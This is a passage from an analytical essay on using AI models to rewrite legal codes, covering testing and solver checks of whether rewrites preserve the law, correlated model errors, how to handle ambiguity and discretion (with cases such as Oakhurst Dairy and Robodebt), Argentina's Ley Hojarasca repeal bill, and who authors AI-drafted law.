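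Padye (2024), in *AI-Driven Statutory Reasoning via Software Engineering Methods*, suggests a stricter standard called mutation testing. The tester damages a rule, then looks for a case that comes out differently under the damaged version. Padye tried this on a US tax provision that gives a taxpayer an extra deduction for a spouse aged 65 or over, provided the taxpayer can also claim an exemption for that spouse. Asked for a case whose outcome would change if that last condition were deleted, Claude 3 Opus invented a couple, Ellie and Frank, who file separately. Frank is over 65 but earns $50,000, which rules out the exemption, so Ellie gets the extra deduction only under the damaged rule. A model that shortens a statute is likely to drop conditions like this one. A government could therefore collect one such case for every condition in the old text before the rewriting starts.

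Software can also search for useful cases on its own. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) presents a tool that does this for programs written in Catala. It runs the program on one case, records which conditions decided the result, then works out what facts would send the program down a different path. On the code for French housing benefits, it generated 186,390 cases in less than seven hours of computing time. The tool looks for crashes, such as a division by zero, and for cases where no rule applies or two rules conflict. It can't detect that a payment of €180 should have been €190. But a government that had coded an old and a new housing law could run the same cases through both and compare the payments.

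### What a clean run shows

If the old and new texts give the same result in all n tests, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that they differ in less than about 3/n of cases. For 10,000 tests, that limit is about 3 in 10,000. It follows from the fact that, if the texts differed in a share p of cases, the chance of n matching results in a row would be (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n.

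In the benefit example, that conclusion would be true because the texts differ for only 1 income in 40,001, but the texts would still not be the same. Among the 5.5 million recipients of France's housing benefits, an error rate of 3 in 10,000 would affect 1,650 people. The limit also applies only to the population that the tester sampled. A uniform draw is no more likely to pick an income of 20,000 than one of 19,987. If real claimants report round incomes more often, the error could affect far more of them than the tests suggest.

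AI-written software can pass all its tests and still contain errors. For *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Forty-eight programs passed 200 random tests each, which is evidence of an error rate below 1.5 per cent. On a million further cases, each program failed an average of 387 times, or about 0.04 per cent.

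Many businesses would accept that rate, but it is harder to accept in law because legislatures write many provisions for people in unusual situations, such as an abandoned newborn or a taxpayer widowed in the past year. A rewrite that dropped one of these provisions could pass almost any random test, even though everyone the provision covered would lose its benefit.

### Testing without an answer key

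A rewrite is in one respect easier to test than new software, because the old law supplies the correct answers. Any difference in results is a fault unless somebody intended it. This works only if the program that encodes the old law is correct, and nobody has worked out the correct result for most combinations of facts. Software engineers call this the oracle problem.

Testers can compare related cases when they don't know the correct result for any one of them. They may not know how much tax a particular person owes, but a blind person should never owe more than a sighted person in otherwise identical circumstances. If a program calculates a higher tax for the blind person, it has a fault.

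Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, wrote 16 such relations for American tax returns with the help of tax experts. They tested OpenTaxSolver, the free package that later supplied sample returns for Law&Order, on tens of thousands of invented taxpayers. The 2020 version gave a credit for low earners to married people filing separately, who weren't eligible, and didn't check an income limit properly. The 2021 version passed the test on the income limit but failed the one on married people filing separately, whom the law by then allowed to claim the credit. Users can be penalised for such faults, because the US Tax Court held in 2013 that even accidental misuse of tax software is no defence against a penalty for an inaccurate return.

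A simple test, such as checking that higher income never means lower tax, can miss large errors. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a single person who earns $20,000 and owes 10 per cent on the first $11,600 and 12 per cent on the rest, or $2,168. A program that wrongly charged 12 per cent on everything would calculate $2,400, but it would pass the test because it would still charge richer people more. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues therefore compare rates of change across several taxpayers. One of their tests uses incomes just below and just above a threshold and checks that the rate changes there, which a flat tax fails. Another of their formulas is also meant to reject flat taxes but would accept this one, because it only limits how much the rate may vary, and a flat rate doesn't vary.

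Padye applied the same idea to the text of the tax code. When asked directly, Claude 3 Opus responded that a certain deduction could not fall from one year to the next, because inflation adjustments only increase the basic amount. Padye then had the model calculate the deduction for random pairs of years and price levels. The calculations produced a counterexample in which prices fall by 0.65 per cent and the deduction drops from $14,600 to $14,500.

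The deduction can fall, but the first figure appears to be wrong. The provision rounds each increase down to a multiple of $50, which gives $14,550, but the calculation seems to have rounded to the nearest $50. Testing whether one result is smaller than another can't reveal a mistake like this, because the comparison has the same outcome with either figure.

### Asking a solver

A solver doesn't need to try cases one at a time. It treats the two texts as formulas and looks for any facts on which they disagree. If x is a person's income, the old benefit rule requires x ≤ 20,000 and the new one requires x < 20,000. They could disagree in two ways:

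- The old text grants the benefit and the new one refuses it. Then x ≤ 20,000 and x ≥ 20,000, so x is exactly 20,000.
- The old text refuses the benefit and the new one grants it. Then x > 20,000 and x < 20,000, which is impossible.

The solver therefore returns an income of 20,000 as a distinguishing case. If the drafter changes the new text to "20,000 or less", the solver reports that no distinguishing case exists. This proves that the old and new texts give the same result for every income, including incomes that no tester would think to try.

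A solver can also separate two readings of the same sentence. Suppose the entire old rule is that a person gets the benefit if "their income is not more than 20,000 and they care for a child or they are disabled". This could mean either that everyone has to meet the income limit or that disabled people qualify whatever they earn.

| Income within the limit | Cares for a child | Disabled | Limit applies to everyone | Disabled people exempt from limit |
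|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| Yes | Yes | No | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| Yes | No | Yes | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| Yes | No | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | **Qualifies** |
| No | Yes | No | No | No |
| No | No | Yes | No | **Qualifies** |
| No | No | No | No | No |

The readings differ only for disabled people with incomes above the limit, whether or not they care for a child. A lawyer can therefore ask officials whether a disabled man who earns 35,000 a year should get the benefit. The solver can't determine the answer, but officials will find this question easier than a general one about whether the sentence is clear.

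Vernie and Grabmair note that in 1957 Layman Allen made a table like this by hand to prove that a formalized version of part of the US tax code was equivalent to the original. Each new condition doubles the length of the table, so a rule with 20 conditions needs more than a million rows. A solver can usually determine whether two versions are equivalent without checking every row.

Vernie and Grabmair used a solver to compare nine models' versions of EU provisions, and had a model turn selected disagreements into short stories. In one story, a gym's manager improvises a contract clause limiting the gym's liability for injuries to €500 and can't prove that the customer negotiated it. Under the version by the model Kimi K2.5, the rules on unfair terms didn't apply to this clause, because Kimi had joined two conditions with "and" where either should have been enough. New Zealand's drafters made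 a similar mistake in their banking rule. Vernie and Grabmair suggest using the same method to compare a statute before and after an amendment. It could also be used to compare a legal code with its rewrite.

Checking that two encodings do the same thing requires comparing their results, because encodings with similar structures can give different results. Graus found that 36 per cent of GPT-5.1's Dutch permit rules that closely resembled the official version gave the official result in fewer than half of cases.

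For longer programs, especially ones that repeat a calculation many times, a solver may need someone to break the proof into steps. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, asked five models to do this for 200 pairs of programs. Automatic checks accepted 56 per cent of the proofs at first and 80 per cent after the models saw what was wrong. The two strongest models reached 97 per cent. When the models only had to say whether two programs were equivalent, each was right at least 66 per cent of the time. That score means little, because all 200 pairs were equivalent and a model that always answered yes would have scored 100 per cent. A government that asks a model to confirm its own rewrite should therefore ask for a proof that software can check.

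### What a proof leaves out

The solver compares two formulas that somebody wrote and has no access to the statute, so its proof doesn't show that the formulas translate the prose correctly.

The problem arises even with the benefit rule. Suppose the new text says "less than 20,001" instead of "not more than 20,000". If the programmer has declared that incomes are whole numbers, the solver will prove the two equivalent. If incomes can include pence, it will return a counterexample, such as someone with an income of 20,000.50. The statute may not specify whether incomes include pence.

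The longer version of the rule poses a bigger problem. Suppose the drafter sets out the conditions as a list that clearly applies the income limit to everyone. If the programmer read the old sentence the same way, the solver proves the two texts equivalent. If not, it returns the disabled man as a case where they differ. Either result concerns outcome equivalence, because the solver compares one fixed reading of each text. Testing equivalence of readings would require encoding every defensible reading of both texts.

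The programmer also has to decide which terms in the two texts mean the same thing. If the programmer treats "emoluments" in the old code and "earnings" in the new one as one concept, the solver will never find a difference between them. Vernie and Grabmair used Claude Opus 4.6 for this matching. Among the pairs of encodings where it could match less than a fifth of the content, 97 per cent came out as equivalent because the solver had almost nothing to compare. Anyone who reports that two texts are equivalent should also report how much of them the comparison covered.

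A solver can also miss a change in meaning if it checks only whether a formula is consistent, as some systems do. A formula is consistent if some set of facts would satisfy it. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives an example in which reversing ">" to "<" doesn't change the result of this check. A rule for people who earn less than 20,000 and a rule for people who earn more would both pass.

Passing a solver's check is still some evidence that a translation is faithful. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) examined 50 reasoning steps that had passed and judged 46 of the translations faithful. One of the other four treated an "or" that allowed both options as allowing only one. With a sample this small, the true rate of faithful translations could be anywhere from 81 to 97 per cent.

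### The 99 per cent figure

In the λ_law proposal, Heydari and Leowald write that researchers outside law have achieved "99% soundness" by having models formalize the same text several times and cross-checking the results. That figure makes the translation step look nearly solved. They cite *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025), which describes a commercial tool from Amazon Web Services. In another version of that paper, An, Bayless and colleagues explain how they calculated the figure.

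The tool checks whether a chatbot's answer follows from a written policy, such as an airline's refund rules. A model turns the policy into logic, and three models each translate the answer. The tool approves the answer only if the translations agree and a solver confirms that the answer follows from the policy. The researchers define soundness as

1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions).

In the main test the tool made 1,689 decisions, of which 10 were wrong approvals, so its soundness was 99.4 per cent.

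A tool that approved nothing would score 100 per cent on soundness. Amazon's tool approved only 179 answers, and about one in 18 of those was wrong. It approved just 15 per cent of the answers it should have. A rival system, LINC, scored even higher on soundness, at 99.9 per cent, but approved only 76 answers and failed to process 696.

The measure makes sense for Amazon's customers, because a company that runs a chatbot wants few bad answers to get through and can send doubtful ones to its staff. A legislature would want to know how often a rewrite that passed the check was faithful. The closest figure in the paper is the 94.4 per cent of approvals that were correct, but it concerns answers about a policy, not translations of a statute. The 99 per cent figure is therefore very weak evidence that models can formalize law reliably.

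### Translating more than once

Repeated translation did reduce wrong approvals in the same experiment. Amazon's tool made 27 with one translation per answer and 10 when three translations had to agree. Correct approvals also fell, from 317 to 169. That loss is easier to accept in a rewrite, because each disagreement identifies a sentence that a lawyer ought to read.

Another check is to translate the formal version back into English. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested this on 227 rules from two Texas codes, one on traffic and one on parks and wildlife. A model formalized each rule, translated the result back into English without seeing the original, and then formalized that English version. A solver compared the two formal versions. When they differed, a model tried to identify which step had gone wrong and repair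 it. This worked well with Claude Opus 4.6 but not with GPT-5.2.

By a separate automatic measure, rules that failed the check had drifted further from their original meaning than rules that passed. But Amrollahi and colleagues describe agreement as "necessary but not sufficient". The two formulas can agree and both be wrong. If the model first encodes the benefit rule's "not more than 20,000" as x < 20,000, it will correctly translate that back as "less than 20,000" and then encode it as x < 20,000 again.

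*claimcheck* (2026) cites a comparison on mathematical statements in which translating back scored 0.65 on a combined measure of precision and recall, against 0.85 for a rival method. Translating back is probably more useful as a way to give lawyers something readable to compare with the statute than as an automatic test.

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) uses a hand-built grammar of English and a solver, rather than a language model, to check whether a model has translated a sentence correctly into logic. The grammar generates the sentence's possible logical readings. "Every student read a book", for example, may or may not mean that they all read the same one. The solver then checks whether the model's formula matches any of these readings. The system gives no verdict if it can't complete the search, but the verdicts it did give were almost always right. When it rejected a formula and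 gave only general feedback, the model fixed 23 per cent of its errors. The model fixed 63 per cent when the system also showed it the closest valid reading.

This method comes closer than the others to testing equivalence of readings, but the tests used much simpler sentences than most statutes contain. The system's logic also has no arithmetic, so it couldn't check an income limit. It covers only the readings that grammar allows. For the benefit rule, it would probably accept both a formula that exempts disabled people from the income limit and one that doesn't, even if a court has rejected one.

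Lawyers still have to do part of the work. An and colleagues tested their tool on an airline's refund policy before and after people spent several hours correcting the formal version. On 62 test questions, wrong approvals fell from two to none and correct ones rose from 11 to 20, although the reviewers had seen some of the questions while they worked. The reviewers also found gaps in the policy itself. It offered refunds for delays of at least five hours, but didn't specify whether passengers who took the delayed flight could claim one. The airline had to decide that, and more translations would not have settled it.

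### When the checkers share a mistake

Repeated translation works best when the translators make different mistakes, and models often make the same ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98 per cent of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same answer when both were wrong.

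Ron and colleagues found the same pattern in their missile programs. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected if their mistakes were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The study repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 human programmers, working separately, wrote programs that also tended to fail on the same cases.

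In that study, groups of three programs that decided by majority vote still did better, failing 131 times in a million on average, about a third as often as single programs. This is consistent with the Colombian result, because Ron and colleagues compared the vote with the average program, not the best one. A government that doesn't know which model is best for its own statutes may gain something from a vote, but far less than it would if the models' mistakes were independent.

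Shared mistakes are a particular problem in law because nothing shows that they happened. In the gym example, the solver revealed Kimi's mistaken "and" because other models had written "or". But Kimi and another model, GLM-5.1, also made the same mistake about when a term counts as not negotiated, and comparing their versions with each other could not reveal it.

A check is most likely to miss a misreading if the same model writes the new text and encodes both versions. Suppose it misreads "not more than 20,000" as "less than 20,000". It writes the new text that way and encodes both texts as x < 20,000, and a solver correctly proves the formulas equivalent. Adding a second model from the same company might not help. A lawyer and a programmer could prevent this by encoding the old statute before the model writes anything and not showing the model their version. A cheaper precaution is to ask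 someone who has read only the old text what happens to a person who earns exactly 20,000.

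## What should a rewriter do with ambiguity and discretion?

Someone who earns exactly 20,000 either gets that benefit or doesn't. Many provisions don't give such a definite answer, because the legislature left a question for somebody to decide later or didn't notice that its words could mean two things. A rewriter then has no single outcome to preserve, and almost any clearer wording will decide something the old text left open.

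### Four ways to leave a question open

Some ambiguities are accidents. Maine's overtime law used to exempt certain kinds of work with perishable food, in a list that ended "storing, packing for shipment or distribution". Drivers for Oakhurst Dairy distributed milk but didn't pack it, so the dairy owed them overtime only if the last item was packing, whether for shipment or for distribution, rather than distribution itself. A trial court agreed with the dairy that distribution was a separate item. In *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy* (2017), a federal appeals court found the text ambiguous and adopted the drivers' reading, because Maine courts interpret the state's overtime law in workers' favour. The dairy later settled for $5 million. If a copy-editor had earlier tidied the statute by adding a comma after "shipment", the dairy would have won.

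Legislators leave other ambiguities in a law so that they can reach a deal. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 gave victims of job discrimination a new right to damages and provided that it would "take effect upon enactment", but didn't specify whether the new right applied to cases already in the courts. A year earlier, President George H. W. Bush had vetoed a bill that expressly covered many pending cases, and in 1991 the two sides still couldn't agree on whether to cover them. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court thought it "highly probable" that Congress had left the issue to the courts, and held that a woman whose appeal was pending when the Act passed couldn't claim the new damages.

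Suppose a rewriter had tried to clarify that Act in 1992. Either "applies to all cases not yet decided" or "applies only to events after 21 November 1991" would have been clearer than the original, but would also have given one side what it had failed to win in Congress. The debates would have been little help in choosing between them, since members on both sides had put their preferred reading on the record.

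H. L. A. Hart, the legal philosopher who devised the park rule, argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that even a carefully chosen general word has an "open texture", meaning that it has clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones. Legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't decided what they would want in the cases they failed to imagine, such as a child's electric toy car in the park. They can write a rule that settles such cases in advance, but only without knowing what those cases will involve.

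Legislators use words like "reasonable" to deliberately leave decisions for later. US bankruptcy law cancels most student loans only if repaying them would impose an "undue hardship" on the debtor and their dependants, and Congress has never defined the phrase. A rewriter could replace it with an income limit, which anyone could apply quickly. But the limit might deny relief to a teacher with a decent salary and a severely disabled child, whom a judge can help under the current wording.

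When a law grants discretion, two officials can lawfully reach different results on the same facts. Under section 1237AAD of Australia's Social Security Act 1991, the government "may" waive a debt if it didn't result from a knowingly false statement and special circumstances, beyond financial hardship alone, make a waiver desirable. Changing "may" to "must" would turn the government's power to waive the debt into the debtor's right to a waiver. Adding a list of qualifying circumstances would exclude anyone whose circumstances aren't on it. A drafter might make either change just to help readers.

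### Robodebt

Many benefits under the same Australian Act depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but tax records usually show only what they earned over a year, or over a period with one employer. When the two didn't match, officials had mostly made enquiries, for instance by asking an employer for payroll records. From 2015, a scheme that became known as Robodebt automated the process. If people didn't supply their own evidence, the software spread the tax figure evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt.

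In a simplified example, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight. The first $100 of fortnightly earnings doesn't reduce the payment, and each dollar above that reduces it by 50 cents, so payments stop when earnings reach $1,100. Mia earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other half.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
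| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit paid, correctly | $0 | $500 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | No claim made | $50 |

The software would calculate that Mia had been overpaid by $450 in each of 13 fortnights and generate a bill for $5,850, even though she owes nothing. Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Someone who earns nothing in one fortnight and $200 in the next should get $500 and then $450, but averaging their income to $100 a fortnight gives $500 both times.

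The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised before the scheme began that averaging did not fit the Act. The proposal to Cabinet mentioned neither the averaging nor the need for new legislation. In practice, people had to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, he said the government had unlawfully claimed debts of more than $1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The Commission recommended that governments let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions.

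Strictly speaking, Robodebt removed fact-finding more than discretion. Under the Act, each fortnight has one correct payment once the person's earnings are known. But officials had used judgement to decide when to investigate a mismatch and what evidence to accept, and the software replaced that judgement with a division calculation.

The people who challenged their debts eventually succeeded because nobody had rewritten the Act. It still referred to fortnightly income, so the government had to concede in court in 2019 that an averaged figure couldn't establish a debt by itself. A model told to simplify the Act might well propose annual income as the test, since that test is shorter to state and matches the records the government already has. If Parliament enacted that version while promising that it didn't change the law, Mia's debt would probably be lawful.

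### Two words with a history

A rewriter can also change the law by replacing a phrase that judges have already explained. Section 2 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires British employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". Lawyers interpret that phrase using *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when part of an underground road collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. An ordinary reader might take the phrase to mean "if it's sensible", and a rewrite in those words could lose Asquith's test.

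Suppose a machine guard would cost £150,000 and prevent injuries valued at £100,000. The cost is higher than the benefit but not grossly so, and under *Edwards* the employer should probably fit the guard. Two plainer versions would give different answers:

- "Employers must take reasonable steps to protect their workers." A court might read this as an ordinary balance of costs and benefits, in which case the employer could leave the guard out.
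- "Employers must protect their workers as far as possible." The employer would have to fit the guard, and would also have to fit one that cost £10 million.

The phrase also affects the burden of proof under the same Act. When a duty uses this wording, section 40 requires an accused employer to prove that it was not "reasonably practicable" to do more. If a rewriter changed the phrase in section 2 but not in section 40, the burden of proof might shift to the prosecution. Replacing the phrase consistently would avoid this problem but not the first one.

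*Edwards* concerned an older statute on coal mines, but the court's interpretation carried over because Parliament reused the same words in 1974. If Parliament had used different words, a lawyer could have argued that it wanted a different standard. A legislature can block this argument with a clause giving the new phrase the same meaning as the old one. The case law then still applies, but readers have to look up the old phrase to learn what the new one requires, so the code is no simpler to use.

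The British tax lawyers who worried about losing the case law on "emoluments" made the same point. A model can't easily identify such case law from the statute alone, because section 2 does not mention *Edwards*. Someone has to give the model the case law or a list of phrases it must not change.

### Who decides that a law is dead?

A rewriter who deletes a provision as obsolete doesn't have to choose its meaning, but people can disagree about whether it's obsolete. Argentina's government calls its current clean-up bill the *Ley Hojarasca*, or leaf-litter law. The Buenos Aires Times' *Milei government secures lower house passage of 'Ley Hojarasca' deregulation law* (2026) lists among its targets an authorisation for colour television, rules on pigeon racing and a law that makes the president godparent to certain seventh children.

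The bill that went to the lower house in April would also repeal law 26.688, on the public production of medicines. The law's opening articles, in Congreso Argentino's *Ley PLN 26688/2011* (2011), declare such production to be of national interest, describe medicines and vaccines as "social goods" and aim to make them more accessible through laboratories run by governments, the armed forces and state universities. The closing articles, in Congreso Argentino's *LEY PLN 26688 11* (2011), are more concrete, requiring the health ministry to promote agreements with universities that have such laboratories and to pay for the scheme from its budget.

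Del Plá and Pitrola (2026), two left-wing deputies who objected to the bill, say the government's case is that this law is rhetoric with no practical importance. They reply in *Supl. (1) al Orden del Día Nº 25* that if the law does little, it's because successive governments have deliberately deprived it of money.

Their reply is good even if they are wrong about the governments' motives. If disuse alone makes a law obsolete, a government can stop carrying out a law it dislikes and then repeal it as dead. The government may still be right that the law achieves little, and Congress is free to repeal it for that reason. But then members should debate whether the state ought to make medicines, which is a different question from whether anybody still needs permission for colour television.

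Deputies disagreed widely about which laws to repeal. *Orden del Día Nº 25* (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, 2026) contains three competing lists from members of the same committees.

| List | Whole laws it would repeal | Includes the medicines law? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 59 | Yes |
| Minority report signed by Farías and two others | 52 | No |
| Minority report signed by Giuliano and others | 13 | No |

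Twelve laws are on all three lists. They include an 1864 law on flogging, a 1923 scale of fees for an office that no longer exists, and a 1996 register of court experts and other auxiliaries that the Supreme Court had declared invalid. Congress could have repealed these quickly. Both minority lists also include a 1975 law, missing from the majority's list, that gives members of Congress passes for free movement and parking.

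The Farías report divides the laws into four groups, which is more precise than calling them all "obsolete". Some have been exhausted or replaced. Some look obsolete but may have indirect effects that somebody should check before repeal. Others still support the work of an office, and the last group express a policy that people may want to change. The report puts the medicines law in this last group, and warns that an emergency decree had already weakened the network of public laboratories by repealing its main coordinating law. It also objects to the repeal of a law protecting theatre buildings, because officials still cite it in decisions, especially in Buenos Aires.

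AI would be useful for searching decrees, budgets and court decisions for signs that a law was still in use, and one recent citation would be a reason to take it off the list. Finding nothing would be weaker evidence. A search for the reports that San Francisco's planning department had neglected would have found little, even though the law still required them. A search also can't settle whether a neglected duty should be dropped or enforced.

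Even the godparent law still has some effect. The majority's bill lets people who already receive benefits under the law keep them, and that clause would be unnecessary if there were no such recipients.

The lower house passed the bill on 20 May by 138 votes to 96, with nine abstentions, and Senate committees cleared it in June, according to Ámbito's *El Senado consiguió dictaminar la ley Hojarasca*. The Senate still had not voted on it on 30 November, when Olveira (2026) reported in *Ley de Hojarasca* that President Javier Milei would press for it in December's extraordinary sessions.

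### What models do with doubtful words

A rewriter who meets a doubtful phrase could ask a language model what it means. Some American judges have tried this. In 2024, federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance dispute that depended on whether installing a ground-level trampoline counted. He also asked models about "physically restrained", a phrase in the federal sentencing guidelines. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes another judge who, in an animal-cruelty case, asked a model about the danger to a dog shut in a parked car for more than an hour in 98-degree heat. Supporters argue that a model is trained on far more ordinary English than any judge has read, leaves judges less room to pick a convenient dictionary, and costs almost nothing to consult.

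Newsom also published a case that shows the weakness. Dictionaries give "toboggan" several meanings, including a sled and, in parts of the United States, a woolly hat. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) recounts that ChatGPT gave only the sled when asked for the ordinary meaning. *Ambiguity collapse* is a good name for reducing a word with several legitimate readings to one, with no sign that there were others. For a judge this is a nuisance, since the lawyers for the other side will raise the missing meaning, but a drafter may write "sled" into the new code without hearing any such objection.

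A model can also give different answers to the same legal question. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) drew 500 questions from real cases. Each included the facts and both parties' arguments, and the model had to say who should win. They put each question to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 several times, with the randomness setting at zero. All three models sometimes picked different parties when given the same question again. Good lawyers had disagreed on these hard questions, so some inconsistency is excusable. But a government that ran its rewriting tool twice on the same law could get two different laws back.

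Newsom got more encouraging results when putting the "physically restrained" question to three models ten times each. The wording varied, but the core of the answers was much the same. The results may differ because defining a phrase is easier than deciding who wins a case.

Jonathan Choi, a law professor, found in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) that models' interpretations depended heavily on how the prompt was phrased and which model received it. *Not ready for the bench* similarly reported that changing only a question's format could produce a very different conclusion. A later version of that study, *Prompting from the bench* (2025), compared models' answers with those of people who had answered similar questions about legal texts. The two sets of answers were at best moderately correlated, which the researchers considered too weak for a use as serious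 as legal interpretation.

The models in these studies are old, and nobody seems to have repeated the tests on the leading models of late 2026. Newer models may well be more consistent, but Vernie and Grabmair's more recent comparison suggests that leading models' answers still differ from one another where lawyers disagree.

Perfect agreement wouldn't solve the rewriter's problem, because a model that gave the sled every time would also remove the hat from the law every time. Corbo warns of an "algorithmic monoculture", in which many institutions rely on the same system and so make the same mistakes. If 30 American states rewrote their codes with one model, a phrase that their courts now interpret differently could end up with a single meaning that nobody chose. Agreement with ordinary people is also a limited standard, since most people would probably misinterpret "reasonably practicable".

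Disagreement among models is more useful as a sign that a provision may be ambiguous. A rewriter could ask several models to apply a provision to the same awkward facts, vary the wording of the question, and send a lawyer every provision on which the answers differ. It could also ask the models for the best argument on each side. These checks are inexpensive and would probably have caught the ambiguous overtime list in Maine, but they won't catch problems that all the models miss. Ho and colleagues argue that AI can speed up the search for legal text but can't take over the discretion involved in interpreting it. For a rewriter, this seems to mean that a model can help find a doubtful phrase but shouldn't choose what it will mean.

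### Leave it, settle it or send it back

Once a rewriter knows that a phrase is doubtful, there are only a few things to do with it.

The cautious option is to copy the old wording exactly. This keeps every defensible reading and all the case law, and the rewriter needs no authority beyond the instruction not to change anything. But it leaves the code hard to read in the places where people most need help. Keeping the old wording while modernising everything around it may also create new doubt, as happened with "consideration" in Britain's tax rewrite.

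A rewriter can instead choose one reading of an ambiguous provision and disclose the choice, as British drafters did with their numbered changes. This makes the text clearer, but someone who might have won under the other reading can no longer argue for it.

The third possibility is to ask the legislature. After the drivers won their case, Maine's lawmakers rewrote the overtime list with semicolons between the items and made "distributing" a separate exempt activity. In doing so, they rejected the drivers' reading for the future, which no drafter could properly have done for them. But legislatures are slow, and they sometimes leave a question open because they can't answer it.

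The case for resolving ambiguities in a rewrite is stronger than lawyers tend to admit. Employers, clerks and software apply some reading of an unclear law every day without waiting for a judge, as the Catala team found in French housing benefits, and the people affected rarely know that another reading exists. The dairy's drivers needed a federal appeal to learn whether they had been underpaid, and few people can bring one over a benefit payment. If the rewriter openly chooses one reading, even a slightly wrong one, the law at least treats everybody alike and critics can challenge the choice.

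The argument for keeping ambiguity and discretion is that the rewriter usually knows less than whoever applies the law later. A judge in a student loan case may learn that the debtor has a disabled child, a circumstance that a drafter or model rewriting the whole code may not consider. Clarifying a deliberately vague clause can also be unfair to legislators who voted for it as a compromise, if the rewrite gives the other side the clear clause it wanted.

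These arguments apply differently to different provisions. Accidental ambiguities are the best ones to settle, particularly if officials and courts already follow one reading and nobody has relied on the other. If money is at stake on both sides, as it was in Maine, the legislature should decide. If courts have since resolved an ambiguity left by a compromise, the new text can adopt their reading, with a declaration. If they haven't, the rewriter should keep the ambiguity unless legislators choose to revisit the compromise.

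A rewriter should usually copy open-textured words and powers that use "may" as they stand, even though they look like the vaguest parts of the code. Examples to help readers can go in official guidance, which isn't binding and which an agency can correct in a week. Writing a court's test into the statute can change the law. Most American appeals courts, for example, apply a three-part test for "undue hardship" in student-loan bankruptcies, which covers the debtor's present living standard, future prospects and past efforts to repay. The Eighth Circuit, which covers seven states, considers all the circumstances instead. A rewriter who enacted the three-part test as a clarification would change the law in those states.

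This approach limits how much a rewriter can simplify a code. The rewriter can delete provisions that certainly no longer have any effect, merge true duplicates and simplify sentence structure, but much of the old-fashioned wording stays. It also leaves the legislature with many questions to decide. If a 10,000-page code had one doubtful phrase needing a decision every ten pages, the legislature would have 1,000 to consider, which would take nearly a year at 20 a week. Members would be under strong pressure to approve the suggested answers in bulk.

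## Who may declare a rewrite faithful?

If legislators approve 1,000 suggested answers in bulk, whoever wrote the suggestions has in practice decided what the law means. When a model drafts the rewrite, an official or a company's engineers could have made that decision, or there could be no identifiable person who did. The legislature's vote makes the new text law, but it doesn't show that the new text has the same effect as the old one.

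### Whose intent does an AI-written law carry?

In November 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, revealed that ChatGPT had written a law adopted by the city's 35-member council. Rosário had typed a 49-word prompt and hadn't told the council, expecting it to refuse to vote on the proposal if it knew. In *The Death of the Legal Author*, Rabanos and Spaić (2026) use the case to test a common assumption in legal philosophy, that people make law only by intending to. Some philosophers add that readers can interpret a law only by looking for its maker's intention. If both views are right, and ChatGPT has no intentions, Porto Alegre's council passed something that is not law and that no judge can interpret.

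Rabanos and Spaić separate three intentions a lawmaker may have. Rosário had a type intention, to make a law of some kind, and a causal intention, to change how people behave. Rosário lacked a token intention, to make a law with this particular content, because the model generated the wording.

Rabanos and Spaić conclude that law doesn't need an intention behind it, and end with a thought experiment. A tribe finds a book of rules, adopts it at a meeting and uses it to settle disputes. Later a member discovers that a thousand cats walking on typewriters produced the text, and that a man collected whatever made sense. The member tells the tribe that it has no law. Rabanos and Spaić argue that it does, because its members treat the book as law and decide what its sentences mean.

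That explains why Porto Alegre's law can be valid, but it doesn't much help a rewriter who has promised to preserve an earlier legislature's intent. A more familiar reply is that legislators make a text their own by voting for it, whoever wrote it. Legal experts in NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) explain that legislators already do this with the work of staff, and that members adopt bills from lobbyists with few changes. Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold put a similar idea into a bill drafted with ChatGPT's help, which attributes any errors to its "human authors" and not to the model.

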